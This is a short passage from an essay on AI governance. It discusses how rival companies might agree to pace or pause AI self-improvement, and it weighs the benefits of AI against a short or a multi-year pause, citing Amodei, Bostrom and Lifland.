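Each company would lose less by limiting self-improvement if its rivals agreed to do the same. In July, employees of several AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Any agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. Secrecy makes all three harder to settle, because companies have good commercial reasons to hide how fast they are moving but need some evidence of each other's pace to trust a shared limit.

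Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei, who began as a biologist hoping to treat major diseases, gives this as one reason for rejecting a full pause, and Bostrom argues that sound policy has to weigh a technology's benefits alongside its risks. A 14-day wait would lose little, because it would postpone the benefits by weeks. Much more would be lost if, as Lifland wants, AI research were paused as soon as possible and countries negotiated a slowdown lasting many years. Lifland accepts that loss because he doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence in the next year or two. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.
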